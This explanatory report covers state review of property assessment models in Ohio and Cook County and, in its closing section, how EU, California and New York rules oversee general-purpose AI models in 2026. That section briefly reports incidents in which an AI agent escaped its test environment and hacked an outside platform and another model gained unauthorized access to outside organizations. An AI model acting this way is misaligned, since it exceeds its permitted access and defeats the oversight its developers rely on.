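Ohio tests the property values produced by county models but doesn't review the models. In each county, an elected auditor assesses property and submits the new values to the state tax commissioner, who heads the Department of Taxation. The department's staff compare the values with recent sale prices, and the commissioner can order changes before tax bills go out.

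### From county totals to a tax bill

The state constitution requires taxes on property to follow its market value, meaning the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Every six years, a county reappraises each property individually. Three years later, it updates the values statistically, using the overall change in each class of property, according to Damon's (2025) *H.B. 124 Final Analysis* for the state legislature. Ohio's 88 counties use different appraisal firms and cost tables, so the state checks whether the results are consistent. Ohio Administrative Code's *Procedure after reappraisal or update* sets out the steps for a reappraisal:

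1. The auditor sends the department a tentative abstract, which lists the total market value of each class of property, such as residential or commercial, in each taxing district.
2. Staff compare the values with recent sales and recommend that the commissioner accept them or order changes.
3. The commissioner sends the auditor a tentative order. An auditor who disagrees with the staff's recommendation has 30 days to request a meeting.
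4. The auditor submits a final abstract, and the commissioner issues a final order if the values still need to change.
5. The auditor multiplies each property's market value by 35% to get its taxable value.

A three-year update, by contrast, starts with the department sending the county its own estimate of how much values should change, so the county knows roughly what the state expects before it submits anything.

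If a class of property is undervalued or overvalued, the commissioner can raise or lower its total value in a district by a percentage, under Ohio Revised Code's *Review of assessment by tax commissioner*. The auditor then has 90 days to apply the change and return a corrected abstract. If the auditor misses that deadline, the state withholds half of its aid to the affected local governments and schools until the auditor complies (Ohio Revised Code's *County auditor to adjust valuation and transmit adjusted abstract*, 2026). An auditor can appeal to the Board of Tax Appeals, a state tribunal, but few do.

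### Four measures of the same three houses

The department's main tool is the ratio study. Staff drop sales that don't reflect the market and divide each remaining home's assessed value by its sale price. Here the assessed value is the full market estimate, before the 35% step. Suppose three homes sell in a district:

| Sale price | Assessed value | Ratio | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|---|
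| $100,000 | $110,000 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| $600,000 | $480,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The median ratio is 1.00, so the overall level looks perfect. IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2013) explains how to calculate three further measures.

- **Coefficient of dispersion (COD):** the average distance from the median, as a percentage of the median. Here the average distance is (0.10 + 0 + 0.20) ÷ 3 = 0.10, so the COD is 10.
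- **Price-related differential (PRD):** the mean ratio divided by the weighted mean, which is total assessed value divided by total sale price. The mean is 0.967 and the weighted mean is $890,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.89, so the PRD is about 1.09. A figure well above 1 suggests regressive assessment.
- **Coefficient of price-related bias (PRB):** the percentage by which ratios tend to change when a home's value doubles. To estimate it, an analyst fits a line to each ratio's percentage distance from the median, against the base-2 logarithm of the home's value. The value used is halfway between the sale price and the assessed value, after dividing the assessed value by the median ratio. Here the PRB is about −0.12, so ratios fall by about 12% with each doubling.

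The IAAO's current ranges, which the Vermont Department of Taxes also cites, give a mixed verdict:

| Measure | Example | IAAO range |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| COD | 10 | 5 to 15 for houses in older or mixed areas |
| PRD | 1.09 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| PRB | −0.12 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

A reviewer who looked only at the median and the COD would approve these values. Yet at a tax rate of 1.5% of assessed value, the owner of the cheapest home pays $1,650 and the owner of the most expensive pays $7,200. If all three values were accurate and the total tax stayed the same, they would pay $1,335 and $8,010, so the cheapest home's owner is overpaying by about 24%.

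The two measures of bias can disagree. In an IAAO demonstration with 36 sales, the PRD is 0.98, just inside the acceptable range, but the PRB is 0.232, meaning that ratios rise by about 23% with each doubling of value. That is a strong bias against owners of expensive homes. The PRD can miss it because a few high-priced sales have so much influence on that measure. The Ohio Board of Tax Appeals' *Decision and Order* (2022) lists the COD and the PRD among the figures in the state's reports on one county but does not mention the PRB.

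The IAAO is revising its ratio studies standard and wants the main test of bias to be a new measure, the Vertical Equity Indicator, which groups sales by value and compares the groups' ratios. After members objected, the board agreed in July 2026 that the indicator is preferred but assessors can use other measures (IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes*, 2026). A third draft is due, and the 2013 version remains the recommended guidance until the board approves a final one (IAAO's *New draft Ratio Studies standard exposed*, 2026).

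### What a percentage increase can't fix

A percentage order corrects the level of assessments but not their fairness. If the commissioner raised all three homes' values by 12%, their ratios would become 1.232, 1.12 and 0.896. The median would rise to 1.12, but the COD would still be 10 and the PRD 1.09, because the common multiplier cancels out in both formulas.

Orders can differ between districts, and the law directs auditors to follow actual price changes in each neighborhood "when practicable". This helps if the undervalued and overvalued homes are in different places, but not if a model misprices cheap and expensive homes on the same streets. Fixing a regressive model, like the one Cook County, Illinois, used for years, requires changing the model itself.

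### Butler County against the state

Butler County, north of Cincinnati, challenged the state's method after its 2020 reappraisal. The auditor at the time, Roger Reynolds, raised home values by about 14%. The state tax commissioner ordered increases of 20% in Fairfield, Hamilton and West Chester Township and 23% in Fairfield Township, which together made up more than half of the county's residential tax base.

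Both sides had sales data from 2017, 2018 and 2019. Reynolds's office counted the three years equally. The state used all three to see the trend but relied mainly on 2019 to set the level, because values had to be right as of January 1, 2020. Reynolds argued that the law required a representative sample of all three years.

The Board of Tax Appeals upheld the state in September 2022. It found that the commissioner had to study all three years but did not have to give them equal weight. Reynolds had offered a different method without proving the state's method wrong, and his own lawyer had conceded that the most recent sales were probably the best evidence. A witness testified that the county's figures came from its computerized appraisal system. The county gave no evidence of how that system worked or how accurate it was, and the state had been able to find the values too low without such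 evidence.

Butler County then had to adjust 48,999 taxpayers' bills by a total of $6.1 million, or about $124 each, according to the Journal-News article *Projected 42% Butler County property value hike is a 'crisis', auditor says*.

The next dispute, over the 2023 update, involved much larger increases. A new commissioner, Patricia Harris, recommended raising Butler's home values by 42%. The new auditor, Nancy Nix, said the figure would be 24% if all three years counted equally. When prices rise quickly, counting the years equally can give a much lower figure than using the latest year alone. For example, if sales from 2020, 2021 and 2022 implied increases of 6%, 24% and 42%, the average would be 24%.

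The state had the better argument about value. When prices rise steadily, an equally weighted average of three years' sales estimates what homes were worth in the middle of the period, about 18 months too early, so it understates their value. When prices fall, it overstates it. A third option is to use all the sales after adjusting the older ones for later price changes. The IAAO's standard allows this even with five years of sales.

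Journal-News' *Local leaders say tax commissioner ‘dismissive’ of Butler Co. property tax hike* reported that Harris also recommended increases for other counties, including 43% for Clermont and 37% for Montgomery. Eight of the twelve recommendations made by then were in the 30s. Butler officials wanted her to account for the pandemic's effect on the economy, but she answered that sale prices already reflected it.

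Nix decided not to appeal, because the 2022 ruling had set a precedent. In July she proposed a 33% increase, which the state rejected as too low in nine places. On August 8 it approved her third submission, with a median increase of 37% (Butler County Auditor's *Butler Value Increases Meet State Demands*, 2023). If a 42% increase would have brought values exactly to market level, 37% left them at about 96% of it. The rejected 33% would have left them at about 94%, which suggests that the state wanted more than the IAAO's 90% minimum.

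### Why the percentage mattered so much

Higher property values don't always raise taxes in Ohio, because a 1976 law lowers tax rates as values rise so that a levy keeps collecting the amount voters approved. But a school district's rate for current expenses cannot fall below 20 mills, or $20 per $1,000 of taxable value. Eight of Butler's ten school districts were already at this floor.

A $200,000 house in one of those districts has a taxable value of $70,000, so it owes $1,400 in school tax at the floor, before any credits. That tax would rise to $1,736 with a 24% increase in value, $1,918 with the 37% increase that the state approved, and $1,988 with a 42% increase. WYSU (2025) reported that the county's local governments and schools received roughly $78 million in extra revenue because of the 2023 increases.

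Harris pointed out that the state receives none of this money, so it has less reason than a county to favor a particular result. Nix replied that local property values do enter the state's school funding formula. In any case, most of the damage to homeowners came from the floor on tax rates, which an accurate test of values could not change.

### The county now supplies the sales

Lawmakers first tried to write the three-year comparison into the 2023 state budget, but a conference committee cut it, as Ohio House's *Hall Issues Statement on Removal of Language to Protect Ohioans* describes. A later bill passed both chambers with no votes against it and took effect on March 20, 2026. The new law requires the state to base its ratio studies solely on sales that the county auditor provides. Ohio Revised Code's *Sales assessment ratio studies* (2026) also bars the commissioner from applying a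 study until the auditor determines there are enough sales to represent the class.

The commissioner has 30 days to challenge the auditor's sample before the Board of Tax Appeals, which must decide by the end of the tax year. In the meantime, the county's taxes follow the auditor's sample. The law lets the official whose work the state is testing choose the test data, though supporters say that local officials know their own markets best. Suppose a district has five sales with ratios of 0.80, 0.84, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.96. The median is 0.88, which fails. If the auditor decides the two lowest were not ordinary market sales and drops them, the median rises to 0.92, which passes.

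The department has some protection. The sample must be representative, and the department receives a form on every property sale in the state, so its staff can see what an auditor left out. But they now have to find the omission and prove it mattered, and they have only a month to file. The new law also doesn't specify how much weight each year should get, so it doesn't settle the dispute between 24% and 42%.

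The first values under the new law are coming out now. Home values rose by an average of 27% in Hamilton County, which includes Cincinnati (Steffen 2026, *Hamilton County home values rise 27% on average*). Nix's early estimate for Butler County was 13% to 25% (WCPO, *Butler County auditor warns of potential property tax hikes*). These figures can't show whether the new rule made a difference without a comparison against the department's own sales data.

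### What a test of finished values misses

A county sends totals to the state, not formulas (Ohio Revised Code's *Abstract of real property transmitted to tax commissioner*, 2026). The test therefore works equally well for any kind of model, and no appraisal firm has to reveal a trade secret. It can also catch a problem that nobody thought to look for. If a township's values are 15% too low, the ratios will show it whether the cause is a software bug, an old cost table or pressure on the auditor.

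The state doesn't learn which of these was the cause. The county has to find it, and Ohio requires appraisers to review every parcel for errors in arithmetic, building measurements and depreciation (Ohio Administrative Code, *Rule 5703-25-13*).

Most homes don't sell in any given year, so a ratio study reflects all homes only if the assessor values sold and unsold homes in the same way. An assessor can treat them differently by accident. If a sale listing mentions a finished basement, the county may update that house's record but still list the basement of an identical unsold house next door as unfinished. The study will then make the county's values look more accurate than they are overall.

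A sales ratio study can miss inaccurate valuations if the assessor changes the values of sold homes to match their prices, a practice called sales chasing. Suppose a town has 1,000 homes worth $200,000 each, all valued by the assessor at $160,000. Fifty of them sell, and the assessor resets those fifty to $200,000. The study now shows a median ratio of 100%, a coefficient of dispersion of 0 and a price-related differential of 1, all perfect scores. The other 950 homes are still valued at 80% of their worth, so the fifty buyers pay 25% more tax than their neighbors.

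A perfect score is suspicious, so the IAAO sets a minimum for the COD as well as a maximum. Its May 2026 draft would raise the minimum from 5 to 10 for most types of property other than houses and lower it to 4 for newer, similar homes (IAAO, 2026). A reviewer can also compare changes in the values of sold and unsold homes. In the example, the values of the sold homes rose by 25% and those of the unsold homes did not change.

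The best check is to repeat the study with sales that took place after the assessor set the values, because the assessor couldn't have matched the values to those prices. Ohio's official study can't do this because the law limits it to sales from the three years before the tax year. But the commissioner can make other studies of property values and use them as guidelines, so the department could run this one separately.

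Rural districts with few sales are also hard to test. In the IAAO's demonstration, the median ratio for the 36 sales is 0.864, below the 0.90 minimum, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.684 to 1.067, so a reviewer couldn't conclude that the district had failed. Combining rural districts with busier ones can hide errors in opposite directions. Ohio lets auditors add individual appraisals to the sample where there are too few sales, but the county that set the values also carries out those appraisals.

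## The failed and rebuilt assessment model in Cook County

Illinois, like Ohio, compares assessments with sale prices and corrects a county whose overall assessment level is too high or too low. That check could not catch the problem in Cook County, which includes Chicago. For years, the assessor's model there overvalued cheap homes and undervalued expensive ones. In 2015 the assessor announced a better model, but the office kept using the old one, which became public only because a reporter obtained the code.

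### How a house got its value

The elected assessor revalues a third of Cook County each year, rotating among the northern suburbs, the southern suburbs and Chicago. Under a county ordinance, a home's assessed value is 10% of its market value, so a $300,000 home should be assessed at $30,000.

Joseph Berrios, who also chaired the county's Democratic Party, was assessor from late 2010 to late 2018. Under him, a regression model first estimated a home's value from characteristics such as location, square footage and the number of fireplaces. Staff then adjusted the estimate in what the office called "hand review". The owner could appeal to the assessor, and after that to the Board of Review, a separate body of three elected commissioners.

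A model like this becomes regressive if it leaves out the factors that make similar houses sell for different prices. Suppose it values every 1,200-square-foot brick house in a large district at $200,000, which gives each an assessed value of $20,000. That is 14.3% of the sale price on blocks where these houses sell for $140,000, but 7.7% where they sell for $260,000. Owners in both places pay the same tax, although the houses in one are worth almost twice as much.

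At a county board hearing in July 2017, a neighborhood organizer said the assessor had valued a woman's house at more than $230,000, though it could never sell for more than $140,000 (Lotus, 2017, *Berrios digs in during Cook County Board hearing on property assessments*).

### A model that the office announced but did not use

Christopher Berry, a public policy professor at the University of Chicago, told the same hearing that five independent studies had found the pattern. From 2011 to 2015, the county had assessed $100,000 homes at about 11.4% of their sale price and million-dollar homes at about 7.8%.

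Berry had already helped build a replacement. Berrios's predecessor, James Houlihan, knew that some assessments were flawed and turned to the MacArthur Foundation in 2009. With $300,000 from the foundation, Berry and a consultant, Robert Weissbourd, built a model that was more sensitive to location and renovation. Weissbourd spent weeks training the office's staff, and in July 2015 Berrios announced that the office had adopted new, state-of-the-art models.

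University of Chicago Magazine's *Value judgment* reports that in 2016 Jason Grotto, a Chicago Tribune reporter, asked Berry how he would react if the office had never used the new model. Berry was doubtful. Grotto then used a public records request to get the code the office was running, and Berry recognized it as the old model.

The office changed its explanation several times. It first claimed to be running both models at once, then said it had found problems with the new one but never specified them. At the 2017 hearing, its spokesman said it had not announced that it dropped the new model because it wanted to avoid "embarrassment for anybody". Berry's guess, which is plausible, is that Berrios never used the model because it would have raised taxes in wealthy areas.

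Ratio studies could not have exposed the substitution, because unfair values after 2015 might have meant either that the new model had failed or that nobody had put it into use. Only reading the code could show which.

The Tribune published its findings in June 2017 in a series called "The Tax Divide", and later worked with ProPublica on a story about commercial property. In a statement reprinted by Capitol Fax, Berrios replied that the analysts were not certified appraisers, that the new model was "highly unreliable", and that the Tribune had included estate sales, which drive down prices. The last objection was reasonable in principle, because an estate sale at an unusually low price makes a correct assessment look too high. If such sales are common among cheap homes, fair assessments will look regressive.

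### What the 2018 study measured

On the day of the hearing, county board president Toni Preckwinkle commissioned an independent study from Civic Consulting Alliance, a nonprofit that worked for free. Its expert, Josh Myers, analyzed 22,653 sales from the 2014 to 2016 reassessments. The study covered buildings of up to six units but left out condominiums.

Civic Consulting Alliance's *Residential Property Assessment in Cook County* (2018) reports the fairness of values after each of the four steps, using three IAAO measures: COD for spread, and PRD and PRB for bias between cheap and expensive homes. These are the figures for Chicago's 2015 reassessment:

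| Step | COD | PRD | PRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 38 | 1.33 | −0.36 |
| After hand review | 24 | 1.14 | −0.21 |
| After appeals to the assessor | 24 | 1.15 | −0.22 |
| After appeals to the Board of Review | 25 | 1.18 | −0.24 |
| Target range | 5 to 15 | 0.98 to 1.03 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

The final PRB of −0.24 means that the owner of a $600,000 home paid a tax rate 24% lower than the owner of a $300,000 home. If the tax on the $300,000 home was 2% of its value, or $6,000, the tax on the $600,000 home was 1.52%, or $9,120, instead of the $12,000 it would have been at the same 2% rate.

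The median ratio was 10.0% in all three parts of the county, so Berrios's office exactly met the one measure that the ordinance specifies.

Hand review apparently helped a lot, but part of the measured improvement was probably not real. Staff changed 92% of the model's values, raising them for 52% of the homes that had recently sold but only 30% of the homes that had not. Sales chasing would produce this pattern. Myers suspected it in 16 of 38 townships after hand review, up from 4 before, and the COD improved much more in the newly suspected townships than in the others. The office's legal director, Khang Trinh, said, "Our office does not sales-chase," according to ProPublica.

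In 2019, readers learned of another weakness in the study. The office being examined had supplied the sales data, and its file for Hyde Park township, on the South Side, left out every sale below $65,000, or 39% of the total. Cook County Assessor's Office's *2018 Chicago Triad Assessment Residential Sales Ratio Study* (2019) restored those sales. Chicago's PRB for 2015, measured after appeals to the assessor, went from −0.22 to −0.37, so the published figures had made the problem look much smaller than it was. The corrected figure may err a little the other way, because files with the cheapest sales can also include transfers that were not real market sales, and the follow-up study's own list of 2017 sales starts at $1.

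The first study still answers Berrios's objection about estate sales. Even without Hyde Park's cheapest sales, it found severe regressivity.

Berrios now accepted the findings, stating in a press release in The Lansing Journal's *Cook County Assessor's Office releases Civic Consulting Alliance study* (2018) that they matched what he had been saying since he took office. A month later he lost the Democratic primary to Fritz Kaegi, an asset manager who had promised to fix the assessments. At about the same time, Berry estimated in an abstract posted by Capitol Fax (2018) that unfair assessments had shifted $2.2 billion of property tax in Chicago from undertaxed homes onto overtaxed ones between 2011 and 2015.

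### How appeals made it worse

Berrios's office had long presented appeals as the remedy for any wrong value. In the 2014 to 2016 cycle, owners appealed 20% to 30% of all properties at one level or both, more than 20 times the rate in the comparison jurisdictions. But appeals made assessments in Chicago more regressive, with the PRB worsening from −0.21 before appeals to −0.24 after them. The Tribune and the University of Chicago found the same effect across the county in every year from 2009 to 2015.

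This happened mainly because owners of expensive homes appealed more often. Few owners of cheap homes appealed, though those who did had about the same chance of a reduction. The assessor's office reduced the assessments of 34% of homes worth more than $500,000 and 6% of homes worth less than $200,000.

When one owner wins a reduction, everyone who did not appeal pays more, because local governments set the total they need and then divide it among property owners. Suppose a town has 100 homes worth $200,000 and 100 worth $600,000, all assessed correctly, and needs to raise $1.6 million. Each cheaper home owes $4,000 and each expensive one owes $12,000. Then 5 of the cheaper homes and 35 of the expensive ones win a 15% cut in their assessments. The tax rate must rise 4.3% to make up the loss. A cheaper home that did not appeal now owes $4,172, and an expensive one that won its appeal owes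 $10,639. The result is regressive even if every appeal was honest.

Berrios pointed out that most appeals did not involve a lawyer and that his office held 77% of its appeal seminars in areas with cheaper homes. The seminars may have helped some owners, but they did not close the gap. A right to object corrects errors only for the people who use it, and in Cook County those were disproportionately owners who had already benefited from the model.

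### Why the state did not stop it

The Illinois Department of Revenue conducts its own ratio study of Cook County. It averages the county's median ratio over three years, weighted by class of property, and sets one multiplier that brings assessments to a third of market value. For 2017 the average was 11.25%, so the multiplier was 33.33 ÷ 11.25, or 2.9627, according to the Civic Federation's *The Final 2017 Cook County Equalization Factor is 2.9627*.

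A single multiplier, like a percentage order in Ohio, cannot make assessments fairer. The owner of the $600,000 home in the example above would still pay a tax rate 24% lower than the owner of the $300,000 home. Ohio's commissioner can at least order different changes in different districts.

The state's study also comes late. The Civic Federation's *Estimated Full Value of Real Property in Cook County* notes that the state did not publish its study of 2016 values until spring 2018, long after owners had paid their tax bills.

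Checks within the county were also weak. Berrios's office did not run ratio studies before sending out its notices, although this is standard practice among assessors. Lotus reported that members of the county board's finance committee were deferential at the 2017 hearing to Berrios, whose party organization assigned campaign workers at election time.

### Publishing the code

Before Kaegi took office, Berrios's staff had to reassess Chicago and hired the software company Tyler Technologies to build the model. The office released it in August 2018 and claimed that it met or exceeded industry standards, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Assessor’s Office releases improved residential assessment model used for 2018 Triennial Reassessment* (2018). The follow-up study in 2019 contradicted this claim. The new model was an improvement, with a PRB of −0.28 against −0.51 for the 2015 model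 on corrected data, but it was still far outside the target range. Only two of Chicago's eight townships met all the goals.

In April 2019 Kaegi's office published the code of its own residential model. The office claimed in its announcement that it had previously released code only under a records request or a court order (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2019), but this leaves out the 2018 release. The new release was broader and included the data used to fit the model, the model's first estimate for each home, and the assessments themselves.

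The input and output files matter more than the code. Publishing code does not prove that an office uses it, as Berry's experience showed. But if the inputs and outputs are public too, an outsider can run the code to check whether it produces the published estimates, and compare the first estimates with the final assessments to see how much staff and appeals changed. This comparison would have been essential under Berrios, when staff changed 92% of the model's values and even the genuine code would have explained little about anyone's bill.

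The office also hired data scientists, who built a machine learning model. Like the tree-based models in insurance, such methods can let the effect of an extra bathroom depend on the neighborhood. In Route Fifty's *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System* (2023), Kaegi said that greater sensitivity to a home's exact location had removed about half of the earlier bias.

For each area it reassessed in 2019, the Cook County Assessor's Office published about 40 pages on its methods. Its *Chicago Reassessment Report 2024* (2025) has a chapter on measuring fairness and breaks its data down by township and community area.

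The Cook County Assessor's Office's *New Study Shows 2019 Cook County Property Tax Assessments Met Standards* reports that the IAAO found the 2019 reassessment accurate and equitable. That was an easy test, because the 2019 round covered the northern suburbs, which had a COD of 11 and a PRB of −0.08 even under Berrios. Chicago, which Kaegi's office first reassessed in 2021, was a much harder test.

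### The $1.9 billion estimate

Berry's September 2025 evaluation of Kaegi's work covers the whole county from 2019 to 2024. He used data from the county's open portal, and the assessor's office neither commissioned nor paid for the study. Nobody had to file a records request, which is probably the clearest benefit of publishing the data.

*U. of C. study finds Kaegi made property assessments fairer* (Sawyer, 2025) reports that in Berrios's last years, the cheapest 5% of homes other than condos were assessed at an average of 12.5% of their sale price, and the most expensive 5% at 8.2%. The rate for the cheapest homes was therefore about 50% higher. Under Kaegi, every price group paid within 10% of its correct share of the tax, and the most expensive homes paid slightly more than their share.

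Berry estimated that owners of the cheapest 70% of homes paid $1.9 billion less than they would have under the old system. To make this kind of estimate, a researcher sorts homes by sale price and compares each group's share of the tax with its share of total value. In earlier work on the Berrios years, he used the homes that sold to estimate the value of all the others.

The $1.9 billion estimate compares real bills with hypothetical ones and assumes that the old bias would have continued, although the 2018 model had already reduced it. The sum is mostly a transfer between owners, so it does not mean that bills fell. Berry told the Chicago Sun-Times that taxes were still rising even though assessments had become fairer (*Cook County Assessor Fritz Kaegi faces strong challenge*, 2026). Spread over six years and roughly a million homes, the estimate comes to about $320 per home per year. The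 study did not examine whether commercial assessments were accurate.

*Evaluating inconsistencies in assessment regressivity across property classes*, a journal article on Cook County from 2006 to 2022, finds that the original problem with residential assessments was smaller than other research suggests. It describes assessments of small residential buildings as only marginally regressive, but finds severe regressivity in large apartment buildings, commercial property and industrial property. How bad Berrios's residential values look evidently depends on the years and tests chosen. The article still supports the finding that owners of the worst-assessed classes were also more likely to appeal and to win.

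### Fairer values at too low a level

Critics of the new system mostly complain about accuracy and sudden changes. Berry found that the median ratio for homes fell from 8.8% under Berrios to 8.6% in Kaegi's first term and 8.2% in his second. His figures include condos, unlike those in the 2018 study. A ratio of 8.2% means the county values the typical home at 82% of its sale price, below the IAAO's minimum of 90%.

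Low assessments don't harm homeowners relative to one another if every home is low by the same proportion, but they make errors harder to notice. An owner assessed at 9.5% of market value pays about 16% more in property tax than the typical owner of a home with the same price, yet the assessment appears low because it is under the legal 10%.

Berry suggested two possible causes, the time lag between sales and assessments and Kaegi's pandemic adjustment. Kaegi lowered every homeowner's assessment because he expected unemployment to push prices down, but prices rose. When later reassessments caught up, some owners faced steep increases. According to the Sun-Times, bills rose fastest in predominantly Black neighborhoods on the South and West Sides, partly because of the adjustment and partly because tax shifted from commercial property onto homes. Patrick Hynes, a suburban assessor who had worked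 for both Berrios and Kaegi, called the adjustment an "unforced error", but Kaegi still defends it.

This was a human override of a model, like hand review, although Kaegi made it openly and applied it to everyone. Outsiders can check published code for mistakes, but they cannot verify in advance a forecast that prices will fall next year, even if it is made openly.

### What open code did not fix

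A model needs correct facts about each house, but the 2018 study had found the county's records of quality and condition too poor to use in modeling, with only three categories for a building's quality. Eight years later, in a WTTW News questionnaire, Kaegi still listed better data on 1.9 million parcels as a goal for his next term.

Some of the errors were large. In The Real Deal's *Q&A* (2026), Hynes said he audited the records in Lyons Township and found many million-dollar homes missing from the tax rolls. In Harvey World Herald's *Cook County Assessor Candidate Questionnaire*, he also complained that owners of vacant lots in Harvey, a southern suburb, were paying tax on houses that no longer existed. Rerunning the published code on the published data will reproduce these errors, so finding them takes someone who looks at the property.

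The other gap is the Board of Review, which can overrule the assessor's values and does not use the assessor's model. In 2021 Kaegi's office put homeowners' share of Chicago's assessed value at 46.2%, but the board's decisions raised it to 52.8%. A study by the Cook County Treasurer's Office attributed nearly 90% of the value removed through appeals from 2021 to 2023 to businesses. Homeowners paid more than $1.9 billion extra as a result. That is about as much as Berry estimated the reforms had saved owners of cheaper homes over a period twice as long.

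Kaegi might have overvalued the office towers, so that comparison does not show that the board was wrong. A December 2024 county study, also by Myers, provides better evidence. It found that commercial property was consistently undervalued, and that the assessor and the board used inconsistent methods and did not share data, according to The Real Deal's *Cook County study reveals systemic flaws in commercial property taxes, urges reform* (2024). Industrial buildings in the northern suburbs typically ended up at two-thirds of market value after appeals.

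Appeals may be shifting less of the tax burden onto homeowners than before. In the northern suburbs' 2022 reassessment, appeals raised homeowners' share of the tax base from 63% to 67%. The increase in 2025 was half as large, according to *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment* from the Cook County Assessor's Office.

### A new assessor

Hynes beat Kaegi in the Democratic primary in March 2026, won the general election on November 3 and is due to take over in December. Donors, including business groups, had put $1.4 million into the campaign to unseat Kaegi over six months, according to Bloomberg's *Chicago Area's $19 Billion Tax Bill Fuels Fight for Assessor Job* (2026). Hynes also received nearly $70,000 from property tax lawyers and their firms, whose business depends on appeals. He called the criticism of his donors a distraction and said that most of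 his money came from "regular blue collar people".

According to the Civic Federation's *The Future of Property Tax Assessments* (2026), both candidates acknowledged during the campaign Berry's finding that home assessments now meet industry standards for fairness, but they disagreed about what to fix next. Kaegi favored more frequent reassessments, which would shorten the lag. Hynes said the office lacked the staff for that and blamed poor data for most of the volatility. He wanted more field inspectors and AI tools that find new construction in satellite images.

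Kaegi's office was still publishing township values in August 2026. At his last budget hearing, in October, he called on his successor to continue the reforms (Quig, 2026, *Fritz Kaegi defends record as Cook County assessor, calls for more reform*). Hynes has promised to be "very transparent with the data" and with the office's "rubrics", which is less specific than a promise to publish working code. Kaegi published the code voluntarily, so his successor may be free to stop. Hynes told WTTW News that he would first finish Kaegi's last reassessment and clear a backlog of corrections, then turn to Chicago, whose next reassessment is due in 2027 (*Pat Hynes on Winning Cook County Assessor Race, Easing Tax Burdens*, 2026).

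## How general-purpose AI models are checked in 2026

Cook County's assessor chose to publish his model, and until recently outsiders also relied on voluntary disclosure by AI companies for almost everything they learned about general-purpose models. The European Union and California now require some disclosure, and New York's rules are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. None of the three requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. The closest equivalent to Florida's site visits is voluntary access, in which a company lets an outside group test its models or read its internal documents.

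### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. A company that puts one on the European market must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or a national regulator on request. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Companies that release a model openly, for anyone to download and modify, are mostly exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation for regulators and to inform companies that build on the model.

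Companies have further duties for the most capable models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

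The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies. Signatories write a framework stating which levels of risk they will accept. For each new model with systemic risk, they send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The Office gets the full text unless a national security law prevents it, while the public gets at most a summary.

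The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A company can skip them if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

The AI Office receives a report but does not approve or reject it, and the model may be on sale before any official reads the report. This is close to file and use in insurance, with no waiting period.

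### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act does not require a company to wait for the result.

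The European Commission's strongest power applies after a model is released. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that "in extreme cases" the Commission "can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work on a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it would do much less about one whose files thousands of people have already downloaded.

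The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account published in December. By early October, more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and copyright, Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

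The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, adds that the Office asked because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Euronews called this the first enforcement test of the EU's rules. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

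Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because it exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a model on the market. If that exemption applies, the EU's duties would not cover some of the most serious failures so far, which happened during tests.

Outsiders have a limited right to object. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a systemic risk. But neither can contest a model's release in a hearing, the way an intervenor in California can contest an insurance rate.

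### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping with biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

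When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, a use that the EU's rules hardly cover. The public cannot get these summaries through a records request.

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No California agency routinely reads the removed material, whereas Florida's sealed envelopes ensure that its commission reads whatever a modeller removes.

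New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, closely follows California's law but allows less time to report a safety incident. It also creates an office to oversee large developers, which must file disclosure statements with it. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates New York's insurers and reviews their rates. The office will write annual reports on AI developers, but it cannot disapprove a model the way the department can disapprove a rate.

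| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives disclosures | AI Office, companies using the model, the public | The public, Office of Emergency Services | The public, Department of Financial Services |
| Approval before release | None | None | None |
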